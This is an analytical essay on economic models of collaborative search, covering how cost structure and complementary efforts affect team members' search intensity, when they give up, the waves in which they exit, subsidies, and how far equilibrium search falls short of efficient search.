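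Talking to each other may be a more practical solution. Identical members both prefer 0.607 to any other shared drawdown, and once they agree on it, neither has a reason to leave earlier. Agreement is harder when members have different costs, because those who want to continue cannot make staying worthwhile for the first leaver just by promising to stay themselves.

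## How the cost structure and the fit between efforts shift the balance

In a pair with running costs of exp(σ²), each member searches at 71 per cent of her solo intensity and tolerates a fall 3.3 times as large as she would alone. These figures change if the costs have a different shape or the members' efforts do not simply add up, but one rule covers all of these cases.

Let a member's influence be the percentage by which total intensity, S, rises when she raises her own intensity by one per cent. A lone searcher has an influence of 1. When two people's intensities add up and they search equally hard, each has an influence of 1/2. The ground covered grows with S², so if a member with an influence of 1/2 searches one per cent harder, the team covers one per cent more ground, compared with two per cent for a lone searcher. Searching harder pays until her running cost rises by the same percentage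 as the ground, and at that point

σ_i c_i′(σ_i)/c_i(σ_i) = 2 × her influence.

The left-hand side is the elasticity of her running cost, the percentage by which it rises when she searches one per cent harder. If intensities add up, her influence is σ_i/S, and the rule is equivalent to the earlier condition 2c_i/c_i′ = S.

When someone joins a team of equals, each member's influence falls, and she slows down until the elasticity of her cost has fallen by the same proportion. The shape of the cost function determines how much she slows down.

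### Cost ratio and cost level

In the introduction to the 2021 version, Cetemen and colleagues write that the ratio of marginal to fixed costs (by which they mean the whole running cost c) governs both intensity and drawdown. This is true of intensity, because costs enter the intensity rule only through c′/c. But the drawdown, S²/(2c_i), also depends on the level of the cost. Using the intensity condition to replace c_i gives a drawdown of S/c_i′(σ_i), the total intensity divided by the member's marginal cost.

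If all running costs double, intensities don't change, but every unit of ground costs twice as much, so every drawdown halves. In a team of identical members, the average find and each member's expected payoff also halve, while the expected search time falls to a quarter. Because each moment of search costs twice as much, each member's expected total spending halves.

Halving the value of the finds has the same effect on intensities and drawdowns as doubling the costs. Urgun and Yariv consider a searcher who works for somebody else and receives only a share of what she finds. Her share doesn't affect her intensity, but her drawdown is proportional to it.

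In the model, if all research costs rose, teams would work on joint projects at the same pace but give up sooner. The effects are more complicated when costs do not all change together.

### Fixed running costs

Let the running cost be

c(σ) = F + σ^k,

where F is what a member pays per unit of time merely for staying active, such as rent for a laboratory, and k sets how steeply the cost of effort rises. The elasticity of this cost is k times the share of the bill that comes from the variable part, σ^k. A lone searcher wants an elasticity of 2, so she searches until the variable part makes up 2/k of her bill. In a pair of identical members, each wants an elasticity of 1, and the variable part makes up only 1/k of her bill. This gives

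σ^k = 2F/(k − 2) alone, and σ^k = F/(k − 1) in a pair.

The steepness k must exceed 2, since otherwise a lone searcher could always lower the cost of covering each unit of ground by searching faster.

With k = 3 and F = 1, a lone searcher chooses an intensity of 1.26, at a cost of 3 per unit of time, and tolerates a fall of 0.26 (her drawdown). In a pair, each member chooses an intensity of 0.79, which is 37 per cent lower, at a cost of 1.5 per unit of time. Her drawdown is 0.84, more than three times as large.

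The effect of a cost increase depends on which part of the cost rises. For a pair of identical members, the possibilities are:

| Running cost of each member | Individual intensity | Drawdown and expected find | Expected time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 + σ³ | 0.79 | 0.84 | 0.28 |
| 2 + σ³ | 1.00 | 0.67 | 0.11 |
| 1 + 2σ³ | 0.63 | 0.53 | 0.18 |
| 2 + 2σ³ | 0.79 | 0.42 | 0.07 |

When the fixed cost rises, each unit of time costs more, so the members search more intensely. They also give up after a smaller drawdown, and both changes shorten the search. When the cost of effort rises instead, they search less intensely but again give up after a smaller drawdown. If both costs double, intensity doesn't change, and the members give up after a smaller drawdown than if only one had doubled.

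An outsider who sees a team search more intensely therefore cannot tell whether the team is better off. When the cost is 2 + σ³ rather than 1 + σ³, the pair searches 26 per cent more intensely, but each member expects to gain 21 per cent less.

Without any fixed cost, everyone searches as slowly as the model allows. If the running cost is σ³, a unit of ground costs a lone searcher σ³/σ² = σ, which she can reduce by slowing down. So can a team member, whatever her colleagues do. The only reason to hurry is the running cost, which almost disappears at low intensities. If the minimum intensity is 0.1, a lone searcher with this cost expects to search for 2,500 units of time, and a pair for 10,000.

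In this extreme case, a lone searcher is already at the minimum, so there is no discouragement effect, but the encouragement effect remains. The pair searches four times as fast as one person at the same running cost per member, so the drawdown is four times as large.

A wage works like a cut in the fixed cost. If an employer pays a searcher w per unit of time, her net running cost is c(σ) − w. Urgun and Yariv write that a wage may raise or lower her speed, depending on the curvature of her costs. But it can never make her faster, because it saves her w/σ² on each unit of ground, and this saving is larger the slower she goes.

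They also work out the best contract for an employer who cannot observe the searcher's effort. In their example, where the running cost is exp(σ), the employer pays a wage of about 1.04 per unit of time and 44 per cent of the value of the find. The searcher's intensity is 1.56, compared with 2 if she worked for herself. (One passage describes this as a higher speed, but the formula and the paper's introduction both give a lower one.) The wage alone would raise her drawdown from 0.27 to 0.33, but because she receives less than half of the value of the find, it is only 0.14.

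Subsidies for joint research could have the same side effect. A grant paid for each month a project continues gives the members a reason to work more slowly, whereas a prize proportional to the value of the find makes them more persistent without changing their pace.

### Steep and gentle cost curves

The fixed cost F affects a pair and a lone searcher in the same proportion. If F doubles when k = 3, intensity rises by 26 per cent and the drawdown falls by 21 per cent in both cases. The size of the discouragement and encouragement effects therefore depends only on the steepness k:

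| Steepness k | Intensity alone (F = 1) | Intensity in a pair (F = 1) | Pair member's intensity relative to solo | Her drawdown relative to solo | Expected time relative to solo |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2.5 | 1.74 | 0.85 | 0.49 | 2.9 | 8.6 |
| 3 | 1.26 | 0.79 | 0.63 | 3.2 | 6.3 |
| 6 | 0.89 | 0.76 | 0.86 | 3.7 | 4.6 |

A steeper cost curve weakens free-riding. When a lone searcher gains a partner, her influence halves, and she reduces her effort until the variable cost's share of her total cost has also halved. A small reduction is enough if the curve is steep. With k = 6, she reduces her intensity by only 14 per cent, which lowers σ^k by 60 per cent. With k = 2.5, she has to reduce her intensity by about half.

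A member whose costs rise steeply with effort saves a lot by easing off slightly, but further cuts in effort soon save little. Most of her remaining cost is then fixed, and she can reduce that part only by finishing sooner.

If neither member reduced her intensity, the drawdown would be four times the solo one for every k, because the pair would cover ground four times as fast at the same running cost to each member. How far the actual ratio falls short of four shows how much persistence the pair loses through free-riding. This loss is small when k = 6 and considerable when k = 2.5.

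Even with k = 2.5, free-riding does not cancel the encouragement effect. The pair searches slightly more slowly than a lone searcher, but each member pays only a third of the running cost she would pay alone, so her drawdown is 2.9 times as large.

The last column of the table moves in the opposite direction from the drawdown. Relative to a lone searcher, a pair with a gentle cost curve tolerates a smaller drawdown than a pair with a steep one, but its search takes longer because the members slow down so much. Judged by time alone, the encouragement effect would appear strongest where free-riding is worst.

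The steepness of costs matters even more in larger teams. In a team of four with k = 3, each member searches at 46 per cent of her solo intensity and her drawdown is 8.6 times its solo size. With k = 6, she searches at 75 per cent and her drawdown is 12.5 times its solo size, out of a maximum of 16. The exponential costs used earlier follow the same pattern. With costs of exp(σ), exp(σ²) and exp(σ⁴), the members of an evenly matched pair search at 50, 71 and 84 per cent of their solo intensity, and their drawdowns are 2.7, 3.3 and 3.6 times their solo size.

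Steep costs also help groups in models without search. Esteban and Ray (2001), in *Collective Action and the Group Size Paradox*, study groups that compete for a prize, such as lobbies seeking a subsidy. The economist Mancur Olson argued in 1965 that large groups would be less effective because of free-riding, especially if their members must divide the prize. Esteban and Ray show that whether large groups are less effective depends on how quickly the marginal cost of effort rises.

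Suppose a group doubles in size, halving each member's share of the prize, while an extra unit of effort still adds as much as before to the group's chance of winning. Each member then cuts her effort until its marginal cost has halved. If effort a costs a³, its marginal cost is 3a², and she cuts her effort by only 29 per cent, so the doubled group does 41 per cent more in total. If effort costs a^1.5, she cuts it by three-quarters, and the total halves. If the cost is quadratic, the total doesn't change. Esteban and Ray find that when costs rise more steeply than this, larger groups are more likely to win even if the members have to divide the whole prize.

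When costs rise less steeply with effort, larger groups are still more effective if enough of the prize is public, meaning that it is worth the same to each member however many share it. The find in a joint search is entirely public, since each member receives the full value of M. Yet with k = 2.5 a pair is slightly slower than one person, because a partner's work also lowers the cost of covering each unit of ground, so a member saves less by searching faster.

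Fixed costs also play different roles in the two settings. Pecorino and Temimi (2008), in *The Group Size Paradox Revisited*, adapt Esteban and Ray's model to a public good and add a small fixed cost of taking part. If the good is sufficiently rival, so that one person's use leaves less for the others, large groups once again fail to provide it. A person can avoid that fixed cost by contributing nothing, whereas a member of a search team can avoid F only by leaving and forgoing any later finds. While she stays, F gives her a reason to work harder.

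### When efforts depend on each other

So far efforts have been perfect substitutes. To cover complements as well, Cetemen and colleagues combine intensities with a formula that economists call a constant-elasticity-of-substitution, or CES, function:

S = (w_1σ_1^ρ + … + w_Nσ_N^ρ)^(1/ρ).

The weights w_i add up to 1 across the original team, and ρ determines how well one member's effort replaces another's. At ρ = 1, S is a weighted average of the intensities and efforts are perfect substitutes. As ρ falls, a given gap between members' intensities lowers S more. As ρ goes to minus infinity, S approaches the lowest intensity in the team, just as mountaineers on one rope can climb only as fast as the slowest of them.

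Member i's influence is w_iσ_i^ρ divided by the sum of all such terms. Let the weights be equal. If ρ is positive, whoever works hardest has the most influence. A member loses influence when her partner works harder, and she responds by working less, so the efforts are substitutes. If ρ is negative, σ^ρ is larger for smaller intensities, and whoever works least has the most influence because she is holding the others back. A member then gains influence when her partner works harder, and she responds by working harder too, so the efforts are complements. In the limit as ρ approaches zero, influence does not depend on who works harder, and neither member reacts to the other.

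Complementarity does not reduce free-riding between identical members, even though it means that a member who slacks makes her partner's work less productive. Each member of an evenly matched pair has an influence of 1/2 whatever ρ is, so she chooses the same intensity. With costs of exp(σ²), she searches at 0.71 instead of 1. If she cut her effort, her partner would work less hard when efforts are complements and harder when they are substitutes. But each member takes the other's intensity as given, so she does not account for this response.

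In the exact weakest-link case, complementarity replaces free-riding with a coordination problem. If two members search equally hard and one of them slows down by one per cent, S falls by one per cent, as it would if she were alone. If she speeds up, S doesn't change. She therefore has no reason to deviate from any shared intensity up to her solo level. With costs of exp(σ²), a pair could sustain an intensity of 1, but it could also be stuck at 0.3 if each member expected no more of the other.

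### Partners with different costs

Cetemen and colleagues illustrate the effects of complementarity with two members whose running costs are exp(σ) and exp(ασ), where α is greater than 1. The member with exp(ασ) has both a higher cost and a higher marginal cost at every intensity. The weights are 1/2 each, so when both members search at an intensity of 1, the total is also 1. (This means that one cannot compare these totals with the earlier ones, in which intensities added up.)

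The elasticities of the two costs are σ_1 and ασ_2. The members' influences add up to 1, so in equilibrium

σ_1 + ασ_2 = 2.

The rule also fixes the ratio of their intensities, σ_1/σ_2, at α^(1/(1 − ρ)). The exponent is the elasticity of substitution, from which the CES function takes its name. Cetemen and colleagues plot the results for α = 2, 5 and 10. The two equations give the following values for one case of substitutes and one of complements, provided that no member is at her minimum or maximum intensity:

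| α | Low-cost member, ρ = 1/2 | High-cost member, ρ = 1/2 | Total S, ρ = 1/2 | Low-cost member, ρ = −1 | High-cost member, ρ = −1 | Total S, ρ = −1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1.33 | 0.33 | 0.75 | 0.83 | 0.59 | 0.69 |
| 5 | 1.67 | 0.07 | 0.60 | 0.62 | 0.28 | 0.38 |
| 10 | 1.82 | 0.02 | 0.55 | 0.48 | 0.15 | 0.23 |

As α rises, the high-cost member searches less intensively whether efforts are substitutes or complements. When they are substitutes, the other member partly compensates by raising her intensity from 1.33 to 1.82. When they are complements, she lowers it from 0.83 to 0.48, because her extra effort achieves little when the high-cost member is searching less.

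With substitutes, the high-cost member leaves nearly all the work to her partner, and her intensity falls to the lowest level the model permits as ρ approaches 1. She contributes more with complements. At α = 2, her intensity is 0.59 with complements and 0.33 with substitutes. As ρ becomes increasingly negative, both members' intensities approach 2/(1 + α), which is 0.67 at α = 2.

However, the team searches less intensely. Cetemen and colleagues call complementarities a "limited remedy" for free-riding, since one member's extra effort has only a limited effect if the other is doing very little.

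Complementarity improves the high-cost member's incentives but also makes unequal efforts combine less well, and the table can be used to separate the two effects. Suppose that α = 2 and that ρ drops from 1/2 to −1 while the members keep the intensities they choose as substitutes, 1.33 and 0.33. The total falls from 0.75 to 0.53 because the efforts are unequal. When the members adjust, the high-cost member works harder and her partner eases off, which brings the total back up to 0.69. The improved incentives therefore make up for only part of the loss.

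A high-cost partner also reduces the team's persistence more when ρ = −1 than when ρ = 1/2. As α rises from 2 to 10, the smaller of the two drawdowns falls from 0.074 to 0.025 when ρ = 1/2, but from 0.073 to 0.006 when ρ = −1.

### When a costlier partner is the better one

In the exponential example, a member never gains when her partner's costs rise. A higher α raises the partner's cost and marginal cost, but it also raises their ratio, c′/c, from 1 to α, so the partner searches less intensely.

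Costs can also rise in a way that lowers this ratio. A member doesn't bear her partner's costs, so they affect her only by changing how hard the partner searches and when the partner leaves. If the partner's fixed running cost rises, the partner has more reason to hurry, which benefits the member as long as the partner doesn't leave too early.

Suppose that a searcher whose running cost at intensity σ is 10(1 + σ³) can choose between two partners, and that the pair's search intensity is the sum of their individual intensities. The first partner's running cost is 1 + σ³ and the second's is 4 + 2σ³. At every intensity, the second partner's cost is at least twice the first's and her marginal cost is twice as high, but her ratio of marginal cost to cost, c′/c, is lower.

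With the cheaper partner, both members search at an intensity of 0.79. The searcher's drawdown is 0.084 and her expected payoff is 0.042. The costlier partner searches at 1.11, so the searcher reduces her own intensity to 0.70. Her drawdown rises to 0.122, and her expected payoff rises by 46 per cent to 0.061.

Cetemen and colleagues prove this result more generally in their supplement, for log-convex costs and efforts that are substitutes. They assume that the partner's ratio of cost to marginal cost is higher at every intensity and that the searcher is the first to stop. (The inequality in the formula for the second assumption is reversed, but the sentence after it gives the intended meaning.) The costlier partner then searches harder in response to any intensity. The searcher could keep her old intensity and still be better off, so she must gain in equilibrium.

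In the example, the partner with higher costs has a drawdown of 0.244, so she is willing to stay longer than the searcher. If her costs doubled again, to 8 + 4σ³, she would still search at 1.11, but her drawdown would fall to 0.122 and the two would be ready to leave at almost the same point. With even higher costs, she would leave before the searcher wanted to stop. The searcher would usually leave with her, because the searcher's drawdown when alone is only 0.026.

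Even so, the searcher need not regret her choice, because she benefits from her partner's faster work while the partnership lasts. She would be better off with the cheaper partner only if the costlier one's running cost exceeded about 18 + 9σ³.

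## Unequal members: who stops first, and when several stop together

If efforts are substitutes and running costs are strictly log-convex, a member's departure slows her colleagues' progress and raises their running costs, which shrinks their drawdowns. Any colleague whose drawdown is now no larger than the current gap also leaves at once, and her departure can drive out others. Cetemen and colleagues call this joint departure an exit wave.

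Suppose that one partner's running cost is exp(σ²) and the other's is exp(σ²)/β, with β above 1. Both choose the same intensity, but in the pair the lower-cost partner's drawdown, the gap at which she would stop, is β times as large. The higher-cost partner leaves at a gap of 0.607. The lower-cost partner tolerates a gap of only 0.184β alone, so she continues after her partner leaves only if β exceeds 3.3. If her costs are half her partner's, she stops at 0.607 too, although she would have continued to 1.21 had her partner stayed.

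The critical value of β is the ratio of a pair member's drawdown to her solo drawdown. It is 2.7 for costs based on exp(σ) and 3.6 for exp(σ⁴), so steeper costs make joint exits more likely. If members could not change their intensity, it would be exactly 4. Holding both partners to their solo intensity also makes joint exits more likely. In their supplement, Cetemen and colleagues conclude instead that it can turn a joint exit into separate ones, but their proof treats the equilibrium intensity as the least costly one for the pair, and free-riding keeps it below that level.

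### Finding the waves

The following procedure identifies every wave:

1. Calculate the equilibrium intensities and each member's drawdown. The member with the smallest drawdown, d, leaves when the gap reaches d.
2. Recalculate the drawdowns without her. Anyone whose new drawdown is d or less leaves at the same moment.
3. Repeat step 2 until everyone still searching has a drawdown above d. That completes the wave.
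4. Start again from step 1 with the remaining members.

When efforts are substitutes, removing the members in step 2 together or one at a time gives the same result, because each departure can only lower the others' drawdowns.

The calculation is shorter if costs are proportional to one another and efforts combine symmetrically. Active members then all choose the same intensity, and whoever has the highest cost is the first to stop. For five members with running costs of exp(σ²)/β, it gives:

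| Member | β | Her drawdown once all costlier members have left | Gap at which she leaves |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 2.05 | 2.05 |
| 2 | 1.2 | 1.87 | 2.05 |
| 3 | 2.2 | 2.36 | 2.36 |
| 4 | 3 | 1.82 | 2.36 |
| 5 | 15 | 2.76 | 2.76 |

Each member leaves at the largest drawdown in her own row or any row above it. Members 1 and 2 therefore leave together, then members 3 and 4, and finally member 5.

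### Why the order is fixed and the timing is not

These numbers depend on costs, not on what the team finds. The gap between the best and latest results starts at zero and changes continuously, so it must pass 2.05 before it reaches 2.36. One can therefore predict who will leave with whom, but not when, because the gap may reach 2.05 quickly or only after a long run of new records.

Members who leave at different times often take the same find. When members 1 and 2 leave, the gap is 2.05, and the chance that it widens to 2.36 before the team sets a new record is 2.05/2.36, or 87 per cent. If it does, members 3 and 4 pay for more search and gain nothing from it.

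A sudden drop in results could push the gap past several members' drawdowns at once, so that they leave together instead of separately. Cetemen and colleagues expect sudden improvements to be harmless. If trials are unrelated, even the order in which members leave is random, because a moderately good draw may satisfy only some members while an excellent one satisfies everyone.

In *Interdependent Hitting Times*, Abbring and Yu (2026) study a broader class of stopping games and similarly assume that conditions may improve suddenly but can worsen only gradually. In their main example, two large stores in a declining shopping mall attract customers for each other, so each would tolerate worse conditions while the other is open. The stores close at the same time if conditions bad enough to close the weaker one are also too bad for the other to survive alone. Otherwise they close one after the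 other.

Abbring and Yu call this a game of strategic complements because one player's exit increases the other's incentive to leave. A search team can have this property even if its members' efforts are substitutes, since a member may work less because of her colleagues but be unwilling to continue without them.

Joint exits do not prove that one departure caused another. Abbring and Yu point out that stores may also close together because the same shock hits them, or because similar stores choose the same malls. Two identical searchers likewise stop together because they reach their common drawdown at the same moment. Member 2 in the table, by contrast, would have continued if member 1 had stayed.

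### Three members with exponential costs

Cetemen and colleagues work out all the possible stopping patterns for three members with running costs of exp(σ), exp(σ)/β₂ and exp(σ)/β₃, where 1 < β₂ < β₃. With exponential costs, total search intensity is 2 whatever the size of the team, and in the symmetric equilibrium they choose, each of n active members searches at intensity 2/n. A departure therefore doesn't slow the team, but it raises the running costs of those who stay.

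A member's drawdown is 2β exp(−2/n), with β equal to 1 for member 1. Only three drawdowns matter:

- Member 1 in the full team: 2e^(−2/3), or 1.03.
- Member 2 in a pair with member 3: 2β₂/e, or 0.74β₂.
- Member 3 alone: 2β₃/e², or 0.27β₃.

Member 1 always leaves when the gap reaches 1.03. Member 2 leaves with her if 2β₂/e is no more than 2e^(−2/3), that is, if β₂ is at most e^(1/3), about 1.40. Member 3 is then alone, and she leaves too if β₃ is at most e^(4/3), about 3.79. If β₂ is above 1.40, members 2 and 3 continue until the gap reaches 0.74β₂. Member 2 then leaves, and member 3 leaves with her if β₃/β₂ is at most e, about 2.72.

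| Pattern | β₂ | β₃ | Example (β₂, β₃) | Gaps at which members 1, 2 and 3 leave |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All together | below 1.40 | below 3.79 | 1.2, 3 | 1.03, 1.03, 1.03 |
| 1 and 2, then 3 | below 1.40 | above 3.79 | 1.2, 6 | 1.03, 1.03, 1.62 |
| 1, then 2 and 3 | above 1.40 | below 2.72β₂ | 3, 6 | 1.03, 2.21, 2.21 |
| One by one | above 1.40 | above 2.72β₂ | 2, 10 | 1.03, 1.47, 2.71 |

(The 2022 version averages the three intensities instead of adding them. This divides every drawdown by nine but doesn't affect the conditions.)

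Member 3 has the same costs in the second and third examples, but she continues to 2.21 instead of 1.62 when member 2's costs are low enough for the two to continue together. Raising the highest-cost member's costs can split a wave. In the first example, if member 1's costs doubled, she would stop at 0.51, too early for the others to stop with her, and they would continue to 0.88.

The supplement prints 4/3 instead of e^(1/3) in two of its four conditions: the one for all three members leaving together and the one for member 1 leaving before the other two. The difference is small, but it makes the list inconsistent. For example, if β₂ is 1.35 and β₃ is 3.7, none of the four printed conditions holds, although by the derivation above all three members leave together.

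The choice of equilibrium matters more. In the first example, suppose that member 1 searches at only 0.2 while the others search at 0.9 each. The total is still 2, but member 2 is now the first to want to stop, at 0.98. With costs based on exp(σ²), the equilibrium is unique, so this choice does not arise. The same four patterns occur, and all three members leave together if β₂ is below 1.77 and β₃ is below 5.84. These limits are higher because a departure now slows the team as well as raising the remaining members' costs.

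### Complementary efforts

For their two-member example with costs of exp(σ) and exp(ασ), Cetemen and colleagues find that the partners leave together when efforts are substitutes and one by one when they are complements. With substitutes, the low-cost member does so much of the work that her running cost is higher than her partner's. At α = 2 and ρ = 1/2, her cost is 3.79 per unit of time and her partner's is 1.95. She therefore stops first, and her partner stops at the same time because continuing alone would not be worth the cost. With complements, their efforts are more alike, so the high-cost member has the higher running cost and leaves first. The low-cost member, who is better able to search alone, continues.

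But this result also depends on how the model treats a member who is left alone. The weights in the formula for total intensity stay at 1/2 after a departure. At ρ = −1, a departure therefore doubles the total at a given level of effort. Two members who each search at 1 produce a total of 1, while one member searching at 1 alone produces 2. With α = 2, the low-cost member tolerates a fall of 0.10 while in the partnership and 1.08 when alone, so she would be better off without a partner from the start.

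Suppose instead that two equal efforts produce twice the total of one, as they do when intensities add up. With ρ = −1 and α = 2, the high-cost member leaves at 0.29. Her partner would tolerate only 0.27 alone, so they leave together despite the complementarity. They leave one by one only if α is above about 2.1.

Two team members can leave at different times even when their efforts are perfect substitutes, as happens when their costs are 10exp(σ²) and exp(σ²). Different departure times are therefore not, in general, reliable evidence that efforts are complementary, although Cetemen and colleagues suggest they are in a two-member team.

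### When finishing later reduces the reward

Cetemen and colleagues model the penalty for stopping second by giving the full value M to the first member to stop, or to both if they stop together, and only a share q of it to a member who stops later. The first member still stops at her usual drawdown, d_L, but her partner must now decide whether further search is worth the penalty.

Let d_F be the partner's solo drawdown without a penalty. If she continues for a share q, her drawdown shrinks in proportion, to q × d_F. If q × d_F is no larger than d_L, she leaves with the first member. If it is larger, she compares M, which she gets by leaving now, with the value of continuing alone:

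qM + (q × d_F − d_L)²/(2d_F).

The second term doesn't depend on M, but the penalty, (1 − q)M, grows with it. She therefore continues only if the team's best find so far is small enough. The penalty makes the number of waves random, because both partners leave together after a good find, while the second continues after a poor one.

When the first member leaves, the team's best find has an exponential distribution with mean d_L, and this distribution determines the probability that her partner stays. For the pair with costs of 10exp(σ²) and exp(σ²), d_L is 0.061 and d_F is 0.184. The low-cost partner stays 99 per cent of the time if a later finisher receives 90 per cent of the value, 50 per cent of the time if the share is 70 per cent, and 8 per cent of the time if it is half. She never stays if the share is below a third.

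### The efficient order of exits

A member decides when to leave without counting what her effort is worth to the others, so members often separate in equilibrium when an efficient plan would keep them together.

Finding the best plan is hard in general, because ten people can leave in more than 100 million sequences, counting joint exits. Proportional costs simplify the problem if total intensity depends only on how many people are searching and how hard. Cetemen and colleagues show that a higher-cost member should then never outlast a lower-cost one. If she did, the two could swap roles, and the team would find the same things at a lower total cost. The only remaining choice is how to divide this fixed order into waves, which leaves 512 possibilities for ten people.

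Cetemen and colleagues find the best one by working backwards:

1. Consider the lowest-cost member alone, then the two with the lowest costs, and so on up to the whole team. For each group, calculate the best drawdown if all its members must stop together. The group with the largest one should be the last to search.
2. For each larger group, calculate the best drawdown at which to shrink directly to that last group. It equals the number of people leaving, divided by twice the resulting fall in the group's total cost per unit of ground. The group with the largest drawdown should search immediately before the last one.
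3. Repeat step 2 until the selected group is the whole team.

In the three-member exponential example, the drawdowns in the first step are proportional to β₃ for member 3 alone, 4(β₂β₃)^(1/2) for members 2 and 3, and 9(β₂β₃)^(1/3) for all three. The drawdown for all three is the largest if β₂β₃ is below about 130 and β₃ is below 27√β₂. All four examples in the table meet both conditions, so all three members should leave together in each, but in equilibrium they do so only in the first example.

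If costs differ enough, the efficient plan also has members stop at different points. With β₂ = 1.2 and β₃ = 60, member 3 should be the last to search. Shrinking to member 3 alone gives a drawdown of 8.5 from the full team and 6.4 from members 2 and 3, so members 1 and 2 should leave together at 8.5. Member 3 should continue to 16.2. In equilibrium, members 1 and 2 also leave together before member 3, but they do so at 1.03.

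The supplement's conditions for the efficient patterns contain another error, with 2/9 and 1/2 in place of the 1/9 and 1/4 that the recursive method gives. This in effect counts member 3's solo drawdown at twice its true value, so under the printed conditions she searches alone in some cases where that is inefficient.

### Subsidising one member

Threats cannot stop members from leaving too early. Cetemen and colleagues note that this is true even if strategies can depend on past behaviour, because a member who has left with her find can no longer be punished. A subsidy can work, and if one departure would trigger others, paying one person may keep several searching.

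In the first exponential example, with β₂ = 1.2 and β₃ = 3, all three members leave at a drawdown of 1.03. Suppose a sponsor pays a sixth of member 1's running cost, whatever intensity she chooses. A proportional subsidy like this doesn't change her intensity, but it raises the drawdown at which she leaves to 1.23. Members 2 and 3 were leaving only because she left, so they now stay until 1.23 too.

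The subsidy costs 0.12 on average and raises the members' combined expected payoff by 0.25. Member 3 alone gains 0.13, so she would be slightly better off even if she paid the whole expected cost in advance.

The same offer to member 3 would not prolong the search, because she already wants to continue for as long as the others do, and a subsidy of a sixth is too small to make her search alone after they leave. Raising member 1's subsidy somewhat above a sixth would not prolong the search either, because member 2 would then be the first to leave, at 1.23, and the others would follow her. Members 1 and 3 would continue without member 2 only if the sponsor paid more than about 40 per cent of member 1's running cost.

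Abbring and Yu likewise suggest that mall operators may do best to focus on preventing the first closure. The case for this is weaker when members leave one by one. In the example with β₂ = 2 and β₃ = 10, the same subsidy keeps member 1 searching until 1.23, which saves the others some effort, but they still leave at 1.47 and 2.71. Cetemen and colleagues propose using the efficient sequence to guide whom to subsidise, but leave open how best to spend a limited budget.

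## How far the team falls short of efficient search

When a member of a team decides how hard to search, she considers what a unit of ground costs her and ignores what it costs her colleagues. Efficient search maximises the sum of all members' payoffs, so it takes everyone's costs into account. With running costs of exp(σ²), the members of a pair get 82 per cent of the payoff they would get from efficient search, while the members of a team of ten get 25 per cent.

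### The efficient intensity

Let C be the sum of the members' running costs, so that a unit of ground costs the team C/S². By the same reasoning as for a member's own choice, raising σ_i by a small amount δ costs her c_i′(σ_i)δ and saves the team 2Cδ/S. Search is efficient when the saving equals the extra cost for every member:

2C/c_i′(σ_i) = S.

Cetemen and colleagues derive this condition for any way of combining efforts. The equilibrium condition is the same except that the member's own running cost, c_i(σ_i), replaces C. Extra effort by one of two identical members therefore saves twice as much as that member takes into account, and in a team of ten it saves ten times as much.

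With N identical members whose intensities add up, total cost C is Nc(σ) and total intensity S is Nσ. N cancels out of the condition for efficient search, leaving 2c/c′ = σ, which is also the condition for a lone searcher. Each member should therefore search as hard as she would alone, however large the team is. As a team grows, more people benefit from one member's effort, but her effort is also a smaller part of the total, and for identical members these two effects offset each other.

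With costs of exp(σ²), efficient intensity is 1 per member in a team of any size, whereas equilibrium intensity is 1/√N.

### The efficient drawdown

If all N members stop together, each extra unit of M is worth N to the team. The team's problem is then the same as a lone searcher's, except that the find is worth N times as much and a unit of ground costs C/S². A lone searcher's drawdown is 1/(2k), so the team's is

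d = NS²/(2C).

When members are identical, C = Nc and the formula reduces to S²/(2c), which is also the drawdown each member chooses for herself. They therefore stop at the right point given how hard they search. They give up too early only because they don't search hard enough, which raises the cost of each unit of ground they cover.

The results for costs of exp(σ²) are:

| Team size | Drawdown: equilibrium | Drawdown: efficient | Expected time: equilibrium | Expected time: efficient | Each member's payoff: equilibrium | Each member's payoff: efficient |
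|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.607 | 0.736 | 0.184 | 0.135 | 0.303 | 0.368 |
| 4 | 1.558 | 2.943 | 0.607 | 0.541 | 0.779 | 1.472 |
| 5 | 2.047 | 4.598 | 0.838 | 0.846 | 1.023 | 2.299 |
| 10 | 4.524 | 18.394 | 2.047 | 3.383 | 2.262 | 9.197 |

Searching longer without searching harder would leave the pair worse off. If a rule kept both members searching until the gap reached 0.736 but their effort stayed at 0.71, each would expect a payoff of 0.290 instead of 0.303. If they raised their effort to 1 and still stopped at a gap of 0.607, each would expect 0.357, achieving most of the possible gain.

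The shortfall grows quickly with team size. Doubling the team quadruples the efficient payoff per member, but in a large team it only slightly more than doubles the equilibrium payoff. The shape of the cost function matters as well. For identical members, the equilibrium payoff as a share of the efficient one is:

| Running cost | 2 members | 4 members | 10 members |
|---|---|---|---|
| exp(σ) | 68% | 28% | 6% |
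| exp(σ²) | 82% | 53% | 25% |
| exp(σ⁴) | 91% | 73% | 50% |

With exp(σ), equilibrium total intensity stays at 2 for any team size N, while the efficient total is 2N. With exp(σ⁴), members slow down much less when others join, so they lose less.

### Longer search in less time

In the abstract of the 2022 version, Cetemen and colleagues report "lower than optimal equilibrium speeds and search durations". The example fits this if duration means the size of the setback a team tolerates. But an efficient team of two, three or four members finishes searching sooner than an equilibrium team of the same size. An efficient pair covers almost one and a half times as much ground as an equilibrium pair, but searches twice as fast.

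For every cost function of the form exp(σ^γ), efficient search also takes longer than the team's own search, but only in teams of five or more. The expected time of either search is d/(2c), where d is the drawdown and c is one member's running cost. Running cost is higher under efficient search, but at most e times as high, because no member should search with effort above 1. The ratio of the two drawdowns has no upper limit.

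A small team that takes a long time may therefore be both searching too slowly and giving up too early. A deadline would only make it give up earlier.

### Dividing the work between unequal members

C and S are the same for everyone, so the efficient condition requires all members to have the same marginal cost. In equilibrium, marginal costs can differ widely. Suppose one partner's running cost is 20exp(σ²) and the other's is exp(σ²). Both choose an intensity of 0.71 in equilibrium, where the first partner's marginal cost is twenty times the second's. The efficient intensities are 0.63 for the first partner and 1.58 for the second.

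The high-cost partner therefore searches more intensively in equilibrium than is efficient. This contradicts a corollary in both versions of the paper, which holds that with log-convex costs and substitutable efforts, each member's equilibrium intensity is below her efficient one. In their supplement, Cetemen and colleagues prove that the team's total intensity is too low, which is true here (1.41 in equilibrium, compared with an efficient 2.21), and then conclude the same about each member. In this example, the conclusion about each member is false once one partner's costs are more than about nine times the other's.

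According to the same corollary, when a team shrinks, the remaining members should search less hard because their effort now helps fewer people. In equilibrium, they search harder instead. But if the members are identical, their efficient intensity is the same in every team, so the claim holds only in the weak sense that efficient intensity does not rise.

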